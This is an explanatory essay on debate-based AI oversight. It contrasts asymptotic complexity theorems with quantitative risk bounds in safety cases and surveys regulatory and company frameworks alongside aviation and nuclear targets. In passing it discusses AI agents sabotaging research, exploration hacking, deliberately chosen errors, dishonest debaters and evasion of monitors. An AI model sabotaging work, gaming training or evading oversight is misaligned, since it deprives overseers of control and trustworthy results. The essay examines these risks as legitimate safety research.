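# Asymptotic debate theorems and quantitative risk bounds in AI safety cases

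## What is the difference between a complexity result and a risk bound?

AI safety via debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems whose work people cannot check directly. Two AI systems argue about a question in front of a weaker judge, the judge picks a winner, and developers train both systems on the verdict. Since 2018, computer scientists have proved theorems about which questions such a judge can settle and what resources this takes. Over roughly the same period, AI companies and governments have adopted the safety case from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. A safety case is a document in which a developer argues from evidence that a system is safe enough to deploy. The debate theorems belong to complexity theory, which studies how fast the resources needed to solve a problem grow with its size. They therefore don't give the probability that something goes wrong,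 even though they look like natural evidence for a safety case.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a zero-sum game in which two AI systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. Training uses self-play, in which the model debates itself many times and the training algorithm reinforces whatever won. In one example, Alice recommends Alaska for a holiday and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge only has to follow this one line of argument to a point that a person can check, without surveying all the destinations. The method depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and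 colleagues treat as an empirical question for each setting. If the claim holds, honesty should be the winning strategy, and developers can use the trained model's answers without staging a debate each time.

### The vocabulary of the theorems

Complexity theorists usually measure a method by the number of basic steps it takes on the worst input of size n. They compare growth rates using O-notation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* defines a cost g(n) as being in O(f(n)) if there are a constant C and a starting size n₀ such that g(n) < C·f(n) for every n ≥ n₀. So 3n² + 50 is in O(n²), but n³/1000 is not, because it eventually exceeds C·n² however large C is.

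A method runs in polynomial time if the number of steps it takes on an input of length n is in O(nᵏ) for some fixed k. Euclid's procedure for finding whether two numbers share a factor runs in polynomial time, since it needs at most about five divisions per decimal digit. Looking for a factor by trying every smaller number does not, because it can take around 2ⁿ divisions for a number n binary digits long. A complexity class is a set of problems solvable within a given kind of resource limit. The class PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs, such as perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns. Irving and colleagues proved that a polynomial-time judge can correctly decide any problem in PSPACE by judging a debate between optimal debaters.

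An oracle is a black box that a computation can query and get an answer from in a single step. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) uses an oracle to represent human judgement. For example, the query might be whether a clause in a contract is ambiguous, and the answer is yes or no. The oracle may also be random, so that the same query gets a yes, say, 70% of the time.

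Completeness and soundness describe how well a debate protocol works. Both assume an honest prover, meaning a debater who follows the protocol and argues for the correct answer. Completeness is a lower bound on the probability that the judge accepts a true claim when the honest prover defends it. Soundness is an upper bound on the probability that the judge accepts a false claim when the honest prover attacks it. Both bounds hold against every opponent, including one with unlimited computing time. With completeness 2/3 and soundness 1/3, the judge accepts at least two in three true claims and at most one in three false claims. Repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict improves both figures. Three independent runs raise completeness from 2/3 to 20/27, about 74%, and enough further runs bring it arbitrarily close to 1.

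### What O-notation leaves out

Suppose one method costs 1,000,000·n steps and another costs n². In O-notation they are O(n) and O(n²), and the million disappears.

| Problem size n | Cost of 1,000,000·n | Cost of n² |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 billion | 1 million |
| 100,000 | 100 billion | 10 billion |
| 1,000,000 | 1 trillion | 1 trillion |
| 10,000,000 | 10 trillion | 100 trillion |

The method with the better growth rate requires less computation only once n passes one million. At n = 1,000, it requires a thousand times more. The two growth rates alone are not enough to work out where this crossover occurs, or whether any input of practical interest is that large. The definition permits this because it requires only that C and n₀ exist, not that their values be known. Choosing a larger C can also allow a smaller n₀. To show that 1,000,000·n is in O(n²), one can take C = 1 and n₀ = 1,000,001,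 or C = 1,000,001 and n₀ = 1.

In extreme cases, an algorithm can count as feasible under the usual polynomial-time criterion even though no computer could ever finish running it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of one that takes 2¹⁰⁰⁰·n steps. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, contrasts an exponential running time of 1.00000001ⁿ with a polynomial one of n¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. Setting the two equal shows that the exponential algorithm is faster from n = 2 until n reaches about 31 trillion.

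Aaronson acknowledges a common criticism of complexity theory, that an asymptotic statement need not logically imply anything about the finite sizes people care about, and that no finite amount of data can confirm or refute it. He replies that science only ever has imperfect theories, and that anyone who rejects the conclusions of the best one available has to explain why. He also notes that polynomial time has so often meant "fast enough in practice" that theorists grew comfortable equating the two. That seems a fair defence of using growth rates to decide which methods deserve attention, but it helps much less when a developer has to put a number on the risk from one particular system. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove, under their assumptions, that a constant number of human judgements suffices to check a computation of any polynomial length, but a constant number could be three or three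 million.

### Safety cases and risk bounds

In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) use "safety case" to mean an organised argument, with evidence for each part, that a system is safe in a particular deployment. Several of them work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. In *Safety cases at AISI*, the institute expects the evidence to include a mixture of experiments, conceptual and mathematical arguments, failed attempts by well-motivated attackers to break the safeguards, and facts about the company and the deployment.

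Safety cases are much older than their use in AI. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates their formal introduction to 1965, in the British nuclear industry, and criticises AI researchers for narrowing the idea. In engineering, a safety case covers a system from design to decommissioning, whereas much of the AI literature considers only a "deployment window" after the model exists. The criticism is partly about engineering culture, but the period also matters for calculating risk, because a probability of harm has to specify the period it covers.

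A risk bound is an upper limit on the probability of a named harm over a stated exposure, given with a confidence level and the conditions under which it holds. Buhl and colleagues consider an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research. A risk bound for this agent, with invented figures, could be that, with 95% confidence, the probability of at least one sabotaged paper getting past the checks in 1,000 runs is below 1%, provided the agent stays in its offline data centre and retraining continues on schedule.

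- The event is a sabotaged paper getting past the checks. "The agent makes a mistake" would be a different and far more common event, and a limit on one does not carry over to the other without an argument.
- The exposure is 1,000 runs. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) makes the point that even a very small failure rate can produce many failures over millions of uses. If each use fails independently with probability one in a million, the chance of at least one failure is 63% over a million uses and more than 99.99% over ten million.
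- The probability is the 1%, and it covers the whole exposure. Quoting it per run would make it a claim a thousand times weaker, or nearly so.
- The confidence is the 95%. It describes the evidence and not the agent: a procedure with 95% confidence yields a limit that really holds at least 95 times in 100. A pure proof needs no such figure, but any quantity that someone has estimated from a sample does.
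- The conditions are the offline data centre and the retraining. If either lapses, the 1% no longer applies.

A risk bound can include the probability that its assumptions fail, instead of only listing them. *Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds* (2026) studies a group of language models that either acts on an answer or defers. Its limit on wrong actions has separate terms for a failure of calibration, the remaining chance of a wrong answer, and information lost in how the method represents the situation. An assumption that might be violated adds its probability of failure to the total, so a 2% chance of being false raises the limit by two percentage points. This only works when someone can estimate that probability, which no one can yet do for most of the assumptions behind debate.

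### Why soundness is not yet a risk bound

Soundness resembles a risk bound because it caps the probability that the judge accepts a false claim, against any opponent. But soundness of 0.01 does not by itself justify writing "1% risk" in a safety case. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) explains that the theorems make correct judging feasible, while a debate safety case depends on additional assumptions about training and deployment.

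The simplest obstacle is working out the resources required. A developer has a fixed budget and questions of a particular size. A theorem in O-notation doesn't specify the resources needed for soundness 0.01 at that size, or whether the size is beyond n₀, where the growth rate starts to be informative. Someone can solve this by working through the proof and writing out the constants. That is tedious, and the answer may be discouraging, but it requires no new science.

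Learning is harder because the cap on false claims applies when an honest prover is there to attack them, and the theorem establishes only that a suitable strategy for that prover exists, not that training will find it. Irving and colleagues call their complexity arguments "analogies only" and do not expect practical machine learning to reach all of PSPACE. Buhl and colleagues require evidence that training has come close to a global equilibrium, a state in which neither debater could do appreciably better by changing its policy. They see reason to fear "bad constants or exponents" here, because a model that knows something by hunch may need an enormous tree of arguments to defend it step by step. A related kind of game can be solved in linear time when it is small enough to write out as a table, which they consider weak evidence for optimism.

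Aaronson explains in his survey of economics that a computer can find an equilibrium of a two-player game in which one side's gain is the other's loss in time polynomial in the size of the payoff table, though theorists believe the search is intractable for two-player games in general. Debate in its original form is a game of the first kind, but its table needs at least one row for every possible opening statement. Statements of only 100 bits already give more than 10³⁰ rows, so time polynomial in the table's size can still be impractically long. A model might also avoid trying strategies that training would reinforce, which researchers call exploration hacking, and Buhl and colleagues know of no robust way to rule this out.

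Brown-Cohen and colleagues define the correct answer to a question as whatever a long computation with access to an oracle would output. The oracle represents human judgement, so human judgement is right by definition. If people share a mistaken belief, a protocol can satisfy its theorem and still give a false answer. Repeating the debate and taking a majority vote reduces random error but not the error people share.

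Irving and colleagues worried about this from the start, citing belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether one already accepts its conclusion. Buhl and colleagues expect judges' random errors to cancel out over training, but they do not know how low the systematic error has to be. Recent experiments are relevant to the assumption but do not settle it. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that debate helped human judges, but in most settings it did not help weaker language models comparably, and it sometimes made them less accurate. This matters because large-scale training would probably rely on models that imitate human judges. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tests whether debate gives a weaker judge a more accurate signal on questions with checkable answers, and describes this as a narrower prerequisite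 than the full safety case.

### Two meanings of "asymptotic"

In complexity theory, an asymptotic result describes how resource use or error grows with the size of the problem, ignoring constant factors. One example is "This method takes O(n²) steps."

AISI uses "asymptotic guarantee" in a different sense. Buhl and colleagues apply the term to an argument that high performance in training implies approximate alignment, and note that other researchers call this an "incentives" argument. The research agenda of UK AISI's alignment team describes it slightly differently, as a proof that a process with "enough resources", such as good human data, training time and network capacity, will meet some specification. In this sense, the effort put into training grows, while the size of the problem may stay fixed. The argument in the debate sketch makes four main claims, covers training through deployment,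 and uses complexity theorems as evidence for part of it. A theorem with every constant written out would be just as good as evidence, and probably better. Conversely, an asymptotic result may have no bearing on alignment, as with the growth rate of a sorting algorithm's running time.

AISI wants such guarantees because experiments on current models may be too weak as evidence about stronger ones, and full formal verification may be out of reach. The institute says it cannot yet build a safety case this way. "Enough resources" has no numerical value, and neither do C and n₀. The agenda does expect a successful guarantee to give a success rate of 1 − ε, where ε is a small error tolerance, which is closer to what a risk bound needs. But learning theory normally treats failures as randomly distributed among the cases. At ε = 0.01, a model that gives 10,000 answers gets about 100 of them wrong.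 If those errors are random, most may do little damage, but a sufficiently advanced model might be able to choose which answers to get wrong and so do more damage.

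## What numbers do regulators and developers need?

Regulators and AI companies mostly use capability thresholds, which describe what a model can do, and verbal ratings such as "low" or "moderate". Neither the EU's code for advanced AI models nor the laws of California and New York require a developer to show that the probability of a catastrophe is below a particular figure. The published policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind don't set one either. But a debate theorem's success rate of 1 − ε only helps a safety case once somebody has decided how small ε has to be, and over what exposure. Civil aviation and nuclear power settled both questions decades ago, and some researchers want the same for AI.

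### Legal requirements

Most of the numbers in the laws determine which developers are covered and how large a disaster must be to count as catastrophic. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train, and places extra duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. Large developers must publish a framework that explains, among other things, which thresholds they use to judge whether a model's capabilities could pose such a risk.

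The thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion measure severity. The only limit on probability is the phrase "foreseeable and material", which the Act doesn't quantify. Two developers could disagree about whether a 1 in 1,000 chance is material and still both publish frameworks that comply.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version that the legislature passed in 2025 barred developers from deploying a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", where critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. Later amendments removed this prohibition and brought the Act close to California's law. Even the stricter version did not specify what probability of harm was "unreasonable".

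The EU's rules go further by making a model's release depend on an assessment of its risk. The AI Act places special obligations on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which currently means models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025). Providers can show that they meet these obligations by following a voluntary code. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) set out the code's safety and security commitments in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*.

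A provider that signs the Code must estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk. The estimate may be quantitative, semi-quantitative or qualitative, so it need not include a number. The Code's examples include the single word "moderate", a grid entry such as "unlikely" probability with "high" impact, and a percentage range paired with a range of damage in euros.

To decide whether a risk is acceptable, the provider defines tiers based on the model's capabilities, and may also use its propensities or estimates of risk. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be beyond what the model has reached. The provider then adds a safety margin for problems such as tests that missed some of the model's abilities, or attackers getting around safeguards. It may go ahead only if it finds the risks acceptable. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that providers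 choose their own level of acceptable risk but have to fix the criteria in advance, so they can't relax them just before a release.

An engineer can easily apply a safety margin to a probability by requiring the estimate to be at most a tenth of the limit. It is less clear what a tenfold margin would mean between two written descriptions of a model's abilities.

Capability tiers also suit misuse risks better than misalignment risks. If a model can't help a novice make a pathogen, nobody can misuse it for that purpose. The risk from misalignment also depends on what the model tends to do. Two models might be equally able to sabotage research, but one might do it in every tenth run and the other never. Debate is a method for changing that tendency, so even complete success wouldn't change a tier defined by capability alone. A developer relying on debate would need to use the Code's option of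 including propensities.

The Code does allow for stronger evidence, since its examples of safety mitigations include techniques that provide "high-assurance quantitative safety guarantees" about a model's behaviour. A debate theorem with known constants and well-supported assumptions might one day contribute to such a guarantee. Providers must also explain to the EU's AI Office why they consider the risks acceptable, and under what foreseeable conditions that explanation would no longer hold.

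### Company frameworks and risk reports

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, is the company's main document for complying with both the Californian Act and the EU Code. It sets three capability tiers for each of three risks: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; and loss of control. At the second loss-of-control tier, a model can reliably evade detection across various evaluation methods. At the third, it outperforms the most expert humans on most complex projects, and monitoring can't reliably rule out that it is evading human control. OpenAI calls most of the loss-of-control tiers exploratory.

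OpenAI estimates the severity and probability of harm in all three areas, but its rules for accepting risk contain no numerical limit. It uses a "holistic judgment" of the available evidence to decide whether a model has reached a threshold. The company also says it has treated some models as having crossed a threshold, as a precaution, because staff could not rule it out. This practice lets the company act on uncertainty without quantifying it, but doesn't help it decide how much risk is acceptable once safeguards are in place.

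OpenAI (2026) says that an older policy, the Preparedness Framework, is still the foundation of how it manages its most serious risks. By August, OpenAI was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or crossing the framework's thresholds, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework describes several of its "critical capability levels" by the additional expected harm that a model could enable on a severe scale. Expected harm is the sum of each possible harm's size multiplied by its probability, so a 1 in 1,000 chance of 100,000 deaths has the same expected harm as 100 certain deaths. But the framework describes the levels in words and doesn't state how many expected deaths would be too many.

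Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, rewritten in February 2026, relies heavily on risk reports, in which staff describe possible routes to harm and make the case for how likely each one is. They state their conclusions in words rather than numbers. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic rated misalignment risk as "low". In a 2025 pilot report on Claude Opus 4, it had rated the risk of misaligned actions contributing to a later catastrophe as "very low", though not completely negligible.

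Even if both ratings concern the same harm, a reader can't tell how far the estimate moved. It could have gone from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000, or from 0.1% to 2%. American intelligence analysts had the same problem in 1951, when they agreed to write that there was a "serious possibility" of an attack on Yugoslavia. When Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, asked his colleagues what odds they had in mind, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. The detailed reasoning in a risk report is more informative than its headline rating, but it doesn't give outsiders a figure they could compare with another company's or with a limit.

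### OpenAI's safety cases for training

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Reinforcement learning is the training stage that reinforces behaviour that scores well, which in debate would be winning arguments. OpenAI describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star", and doubts that they can easily be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because complex new behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

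OpenAI's guidelines cover alignment training, containment and monitoring, but The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* points out that they don't cover deployment. Developers would track how far models recognise that they are in a test, and set thresholds that block further progress. According to *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, several senior managers could each veto a run. A run would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert about it within a set time.

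Some of these requirements involve numbers that a developer can measure, but none is a probability of harm. For example, OpenAI recommends a monitor with high recall, meaning one that catches a large share of misaligned actions. Suppose a monitor misses 5% of misaligned actions and is equally likely to miss any of them. If an agent attempts one misaligned action in every 10,000 tasks, then one task in 200,000 contains a misaligned action that goes unnoticed. If the agent attempts one in every 100 tasks, the figure is one in 2,000. The monitor's recall is the same in both cases, so a safety case would also need evidence about how often the agent attempts misaligned actions.

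In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi welcomed the guidelines but did not think following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. One criticism concerns the section on residual risk, which relies on listing the remaining risks, since even a long, careful list can omit the most important one.

OpenAI has since gone beyond guidelines. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) reports that the company has introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal deployment, and another before external deployment.

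A newer proposal does include a numerical measure. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report from 1 December, describes a call by OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman for shared limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before crossing each limit. For the first one, the evidence would focus on whether people can monitor the model. OpenAI suggests basing the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. If a model assigned probabilities p₁, …, p_N to the N words (or parts of words) that actually came next, then

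perplexity = exp(−(1/N) · Σ ln pᵢ).

A model that gave every correct word a probability of 1/8 would have a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing evenly between eight words. Lower perplexity means better prediction.

Perplexity depends on the text and on how the model divides it into pieces, so figures from different companies are hard to compare. According to InfoCom, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges this difficulty and also acknowledges that the measure misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. More importantly for a safety case, perplexity measures capability and doesn't refer to any particular harm or time period. It could determine when a developer has to produce a safety case, but not whether the case is good enough.

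### Numerical targets in aviation and nuclear power

Aviation regulators sort failures by their consequences. Under guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration and its European counterpart, a catastrophic failure condition, usually one that would destroy the aircraft and kill many people, should have an average probability of no more than about one in a billion per flight hour. The limit is one in ten million for a hazardous failure and one in 100,000 for a major one.

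The European guidance explains the origin of the one-in-a-billion target. Historically, serious accidents happened about once per million flight hours, and aircraft system failures caused about a tenth of them. Regulators did not want new designs to be worse, so they allowed one such accident per ten million hours. They then assumed, admittedly arbitrarily, that an aircraft has about 100 potential catastrophic failure conditions. Dividing 10⁻⁷ by 100 gives a limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for each condition.

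A billion hours is about 114,000 years, so manufacturers can't confirm the target with test flights. They calculate failure rates from the components, many of which have long service records. Suppose an aircraft has two control channels and each fails once per 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, the probability that both fail in the same hour is 10⁻¹⁰. But if one failure in every hundred has a cause that disables both channels, the probability is about 10⁻⁷, a thousand times higher. Engineers can reduce this risk by separating the channels physically or using different designs. Feakins and colleagues credit the safety of aircraft to engineering decisions made throughout development rather than to uneventful test flights. Keeping failures independent may be harder with AI models, since two copies of a model are likely to have the same blind spots.

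Aviation regulators assign software a level from A to E according to how serious its failure would be, and require more thorough development and checking for software whose failure would be more serious. Even they don't set a numerical failure rate for software mistakes, because a programming mistake causes the same failure whenever the same conditions arise, while a component may wear out at an unpredictable moment. A neural network seems closer to software than to a mechanical component in this respect, so aviation is a weaker precedent for numerical AI limits than it first appears.

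Nuclear regulators use several units of exposure, including person-years and reactor-years. Under the safety goals that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted in 1986, reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of prompt death that people living near a plant face from other accidents. There is a similar goal for cancer. Other accidents killed about 5 in 10,000 Americans a year at the time, so the first goal allows a risk of one in two million per person per year. For engineering decisions, the Commission uses figures of about one damaged core per 10,000 reactor-years and one large early release of radioactivity per 100,000 reactor-years.

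British regulators use two risk levels. For a member of the public, the annual risk of death from accidents at a site should be below 1 in 10,000. Inspectors normally stop pressing for improvements once the risk is below 1 in a million. Between the two levels, the operator must keep reducing the risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

The American goals followed a long dispute about whether anyone could calculate such small probabilities. In 1975, a study led by the engineer Norman Rasmussen for the Commission used diagrams of possible failures to estimate one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years. In 1978, a review panel supported the general method but concluded that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty. The Commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary in January 1979. Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partially melted after a loss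 of coolant and operator mistakes. Rasmussen's team had identified small coolant leaks and human error as major sources of risk, and the accident revived interest in their approach.

Power reactors have since run for about 20,000 reactor-years worldwide, which is enough for a rough check. If we count only Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and the three reactors at Fukushima, there has been one core-damage accident per 4,000 reactor-years. This is worse than the American figure of one in 10,000, though many of those years come from older designs and from countries with different rules. AI developers have no comparable record, because no catastrophe of the relevant kind has occurred and companies replace their models within months. They also have no agreed equivalent of the flight hour, since a developer could count queries, agent runs, hours of autonomous work or years of deployment.

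### The dispute over numerical limits for AI

Experts at a meeting reported by Oxford's AI Governance Initiative (AIGI, 2025) favoured quantitative risk tiers wherever modelling is possible. Knowing that an AI model has a dangerous capability isn't enough for the public to judge how much harm to expect. A quantitative risk model can also separate safeguards that make harm less likely from those that make it less severe. Where quantitative modelling isn't possible, the experts recommended systematic qualitative modelling.

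Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung made a more cautious proposal in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024). A company using a risk threshold might decide, for example, that its model must not raise the probability of a certain amount of damage from cybercrime by more than a stated number of percentage points. They think risk thresholds are more principled than capability thresholds but much harder to evaluate reliably. They therefore recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and for now base decisions mainly on capability thresholds. They also think regulators have the most legitimacy to choose the risk limits.

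Someone eventually has to choose the numbers that define unacceptable risk. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) uses "safe enough" interchangeably with "does not pose unacceptable risk". That definition is reasonable, but it doesn't specify what level of risk is unacceptable, and a company that sets the level itself has a commercial interest in the choice.

Critics object that such numbers would give false precision. Most catastrophic harms from AI have no accident rate, so the figures would come from expert judgement. Suppose three experts put the probability of some harm at 1 in 100, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million. Their ordinary average is about 1 in 300, while their geometric mean, which averages the exponents, is 1 in 10,000. If the limit were 1 in 1,000, the first figure could justify holding the model back and the second could justify releasing it. A report that gave only one of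 these figures would also hide the experts' disagreement.

Omitted risks are another source of error, and averaging can't correct for them. People had the same worry about early reactor studies, but a reactor's designers at least know what its parts are for, whereas an AI model can acquire abilities that nobody planned. A numerical limit could also encourage developers to adjust uncertain assumptions until the total came out below it. Safety engineers use the term "paper safety" for documents that serve only to rubber-stamp a system, and Feakins and colleagues warn that AI safety cases could become such documents.

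Supporters of numerical limits reply that verbal ratings depend on the same uncertain judgements and make them harder to inspect. If a company writes "low", critics can't identify the assumption they disagree with, add the risk to other risks, or later show that the estimate was wrong. A number can also come with a range. A range of 1 in a million to 1 in 100 looks embarrassingly wide, but it accurately describes the three experts' disagreement. Rasmussen's critics similarly rejected the stated uncertainty but kept the method.

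The supporters seem right that developers should publish their estimates, with ranges and the reasoning behind them. That doesn't mean a single number should already decide whether a model is released. For a system whose safety depends on debate, a developer could measure the number of runs per year and the monitor's performance on planted examples. The probability that training has produced an honest debater would still be largely guesswork, and it could easily have the largest effect on the total. A combined figure would be more useful if developers also reported the measured and guessed parts separately, because readers could then see which part further research would improve.

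| Who sets the requirement | What they require | Form |
|---|---|---|
| California | A published framework with thresholds for catastrophic risk; harm starts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion | Capability thresholds chosen by the developer; verbal standard for probability |
| New York, from January 2027 | A framework similar to California's | Capability thresholds chosen by the developer; verbal standard for probability |
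| EU Code of Practice | Estimates of probability and severity, measurable tiers and a safety margin | Capability thresholds; probabilities optional |
| OpenAI, governance framework | Three tiers per risk and acceptable remaining risk | Capability thresholds and overall judgement |
| OpenAI, safety cases for training | Documentation, vetoes, monitoring and blocking thresholds before a run continues | Structured argument with some measurable limits; no probability of harm |
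| OpenAI, December 2026 proposal | Adequate safeguards before a model passes each shared limit | Capability threshold, based partly on perplexity |
| Google DeepMind | Assessment against critical capability levels | Capability thresholds |
| Anthropic | Risk reports and system cards | Verbal rating, such as "low" |
| US and European aviation regulators | At most about 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for each catastrophic failure condition | Probability; assurance levels for software |
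| US nuclear regulator | About 10⁻⁴ damaged cores and 10⁻⁵ large early releases per reactor-year | Expected frequency |
| British nuclear regulator | Risk of death from site accidents below 10⁻⁴ per person per year, with 10⁻⁶ as the objective | Probability |

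## What does it mean that debate can decide PSPACE or NEXP?

The original debate theorem covers every problem in PSPACE, and a later protocol extends it to NEXP, a class that theorists believe is larger. Both results assume debaters with unlimited computing power who never make a mistake. When researchers tried debate with people, they found a problem that this assumption had hidden.

### How a short debate settles a long computation

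Irving and colleagues reach PSPACE by adding one turn at a time. They replace the human judge with a polynomial-time program H that labels statements true or false. With no debaters, H can only settle problems it can solve itself. If one AI system may propose a solution x, H can settle any problem whose solutions are easy to check, such as a large sudoku. If a second system may then reply with an objection y, the first one wins when

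∃x ∀y: H(q, x, y) = 1,

meaning that for question q there is some statement x that survives every possible reply y. Each further turn adds another "there exists" or "for all". Once the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, formulas like this cover all of PSPACE. Debate in this form can't go further, because a computer can work out who would win by trying the possible debates one after another, and it only needs enough memory for one transcript at a time.

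Halving gives a more concrete proof. A computer's configuration is everything it holds at one moment, including its place in the program. Suppose a computation takes 2²⁰ steps (1,048,576) and each configuration fits in 1,000 bits. Everyone knows the starting configuration. Alice states the final one, and Bob says it's wrong.

1. Alice states the configuration at the midpoint, step 524,288.
2. Bob chooses which half to dispute. If he chooses the first half, Alice next states the configuration at step 262,144.
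3. They continue halving. After 20 rounds, only one step is left.
4. The judge carries out that step and compares the result with what Alice claimed.

If Alice's final configuration is false, at least one half must be false, because if both were true, the computer would reach her midpoint and then her final configuration. Bob picks a false half in every round, so the last step is also false, and the judge sees that it is. If Alice is honest, both halves are true in every round, so Bob has no false half to pick. The judge carries out one step instead of a million, and Alice states only 20 midpoints, or 20,000 bits.

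The same method works for much longer computations. A computer whose configuration has S bits has at most 2ˢ different configurations, and if it returned to an earlier one it would loop forever. Any computation that finishes therefore takes fewer than 2ˢ steps, so S rounds are enough to settle it. If each configuration has 1,000 bits, a debate of 1,000 rounds and about a million bits can settle a computation of nearly 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps.

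The judge doesn't have to read the whole debate either. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) count the bits the judge has to read. If a circuit of s simple logic gates can compute the answer, log₂ s + 3 bits are enough. For a circuit of 2²⁰ gates, Alice writes down the output of every gate and Bob uses 20 bits to name one that he disputes. The judge reads those 20 bits, the gate's claimed output and its two inputs, which makes 23 bits. The theorem gives an explicit constant, which is unusual for this field, but it only bounds how much the judge reads. The proof assumes all-powerful debaters and a judge who never misreads anything, so the result doesn't include an error rate.

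### How cross-examination extends debate to NEXP

Halving stops working when a configuration is too long for the judge to read. Alice then has to describe it loosely, and she can later change what she says she meant. *Writeup* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, 2020) describes this happening when people debated physics.

One of their examples involves an iceberg with a large air bubble, floating in a tub. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so water spills over the side. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but that doesn't make the water spill. If it means the ice and the air together, an increase in displacement would make the water spill, but the displacement doesn't increase. The debater could use whichever meaning suited the challenge, and it was difficult to explain this trick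 to a judge within 250 characters.

Their remedy is cross-examination. Bob can question a copy of Alice that was saved when she made her statement and hasn't seen the debate since. If the copy says she meant only the ice, Bob disputes the spilling. If it says she meant the ice and the air, he disputes the increase. If different copies give different answers, he shows the judge the contradiction.

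Letting Bob question separate copies of Alice raises the power of debate to NEXP, the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check in exponential time. These solutions may be exponentially long. For example, a short rule might describe 2¹⁰⁰ constraints, and the question might be whether any set of choices satisfies them all. Nobody could write such a solution down, but Bob can ask the copies about individual bits of it. Because no copy knows where the debate has gone, their answers behave like a single document that Alice committed to at the start. If the solution is wrong, Bob finds a flaw and shows the judge only the few bits around it. If Alice then contradicts the document, he questions more copies. If each copy gives the original answer more than half the time, the chance that ten copies all fail to give it is less than 1 in 1,024.

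Unlike people, AI models can be copied like this, so the idea suits its intended use. Training may be a bigger difficulty. Barnes and colleagues suspected that the game has no equilibrium, because each debater has to coordinate with its own copies while staying unpredictable to an opponent that is also a copy. That would be a problem for the debate safety case sketch, which needs training to come close to an equilibrium.

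### Why a single AI system isn't enough

A polynomial-time judge can also decide PSPACE problems with only one untrusted prover. Adi Shamir's theorem, IP = PSPACE, shows that the prover can convince the judge by answering a series of partly random questions. If this worked for human judgement, developers wouldn't need a second debater.

Shamir's method first turns logic into arithmetic. True becomes 1, false becomes 0, "x and y" becomes x·y, and "x or y" becomes 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y). The judge can then test the formula at values other than 0 and 1, working with remainders after division by a large prime p. Two different polynomials of degree d in one variable agree on at most d of the p values, so a prover who substitutes a false polynomial passes one random test with probability at most d/p. If d is 10 and p is about a billion, this bound is about 1 in 100 million.

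That number would be very useful in a safety case, but the method requires the judge to rewrite the whole problem as arithmetic, and nobody can do that with a person's judgement. For example, a lawyer can say whether a clause is ambiguous, but the method also needs an answer when a bit in the clause's encoding is replaced by a number such as 7,412, and the lawyer has no way to give one.

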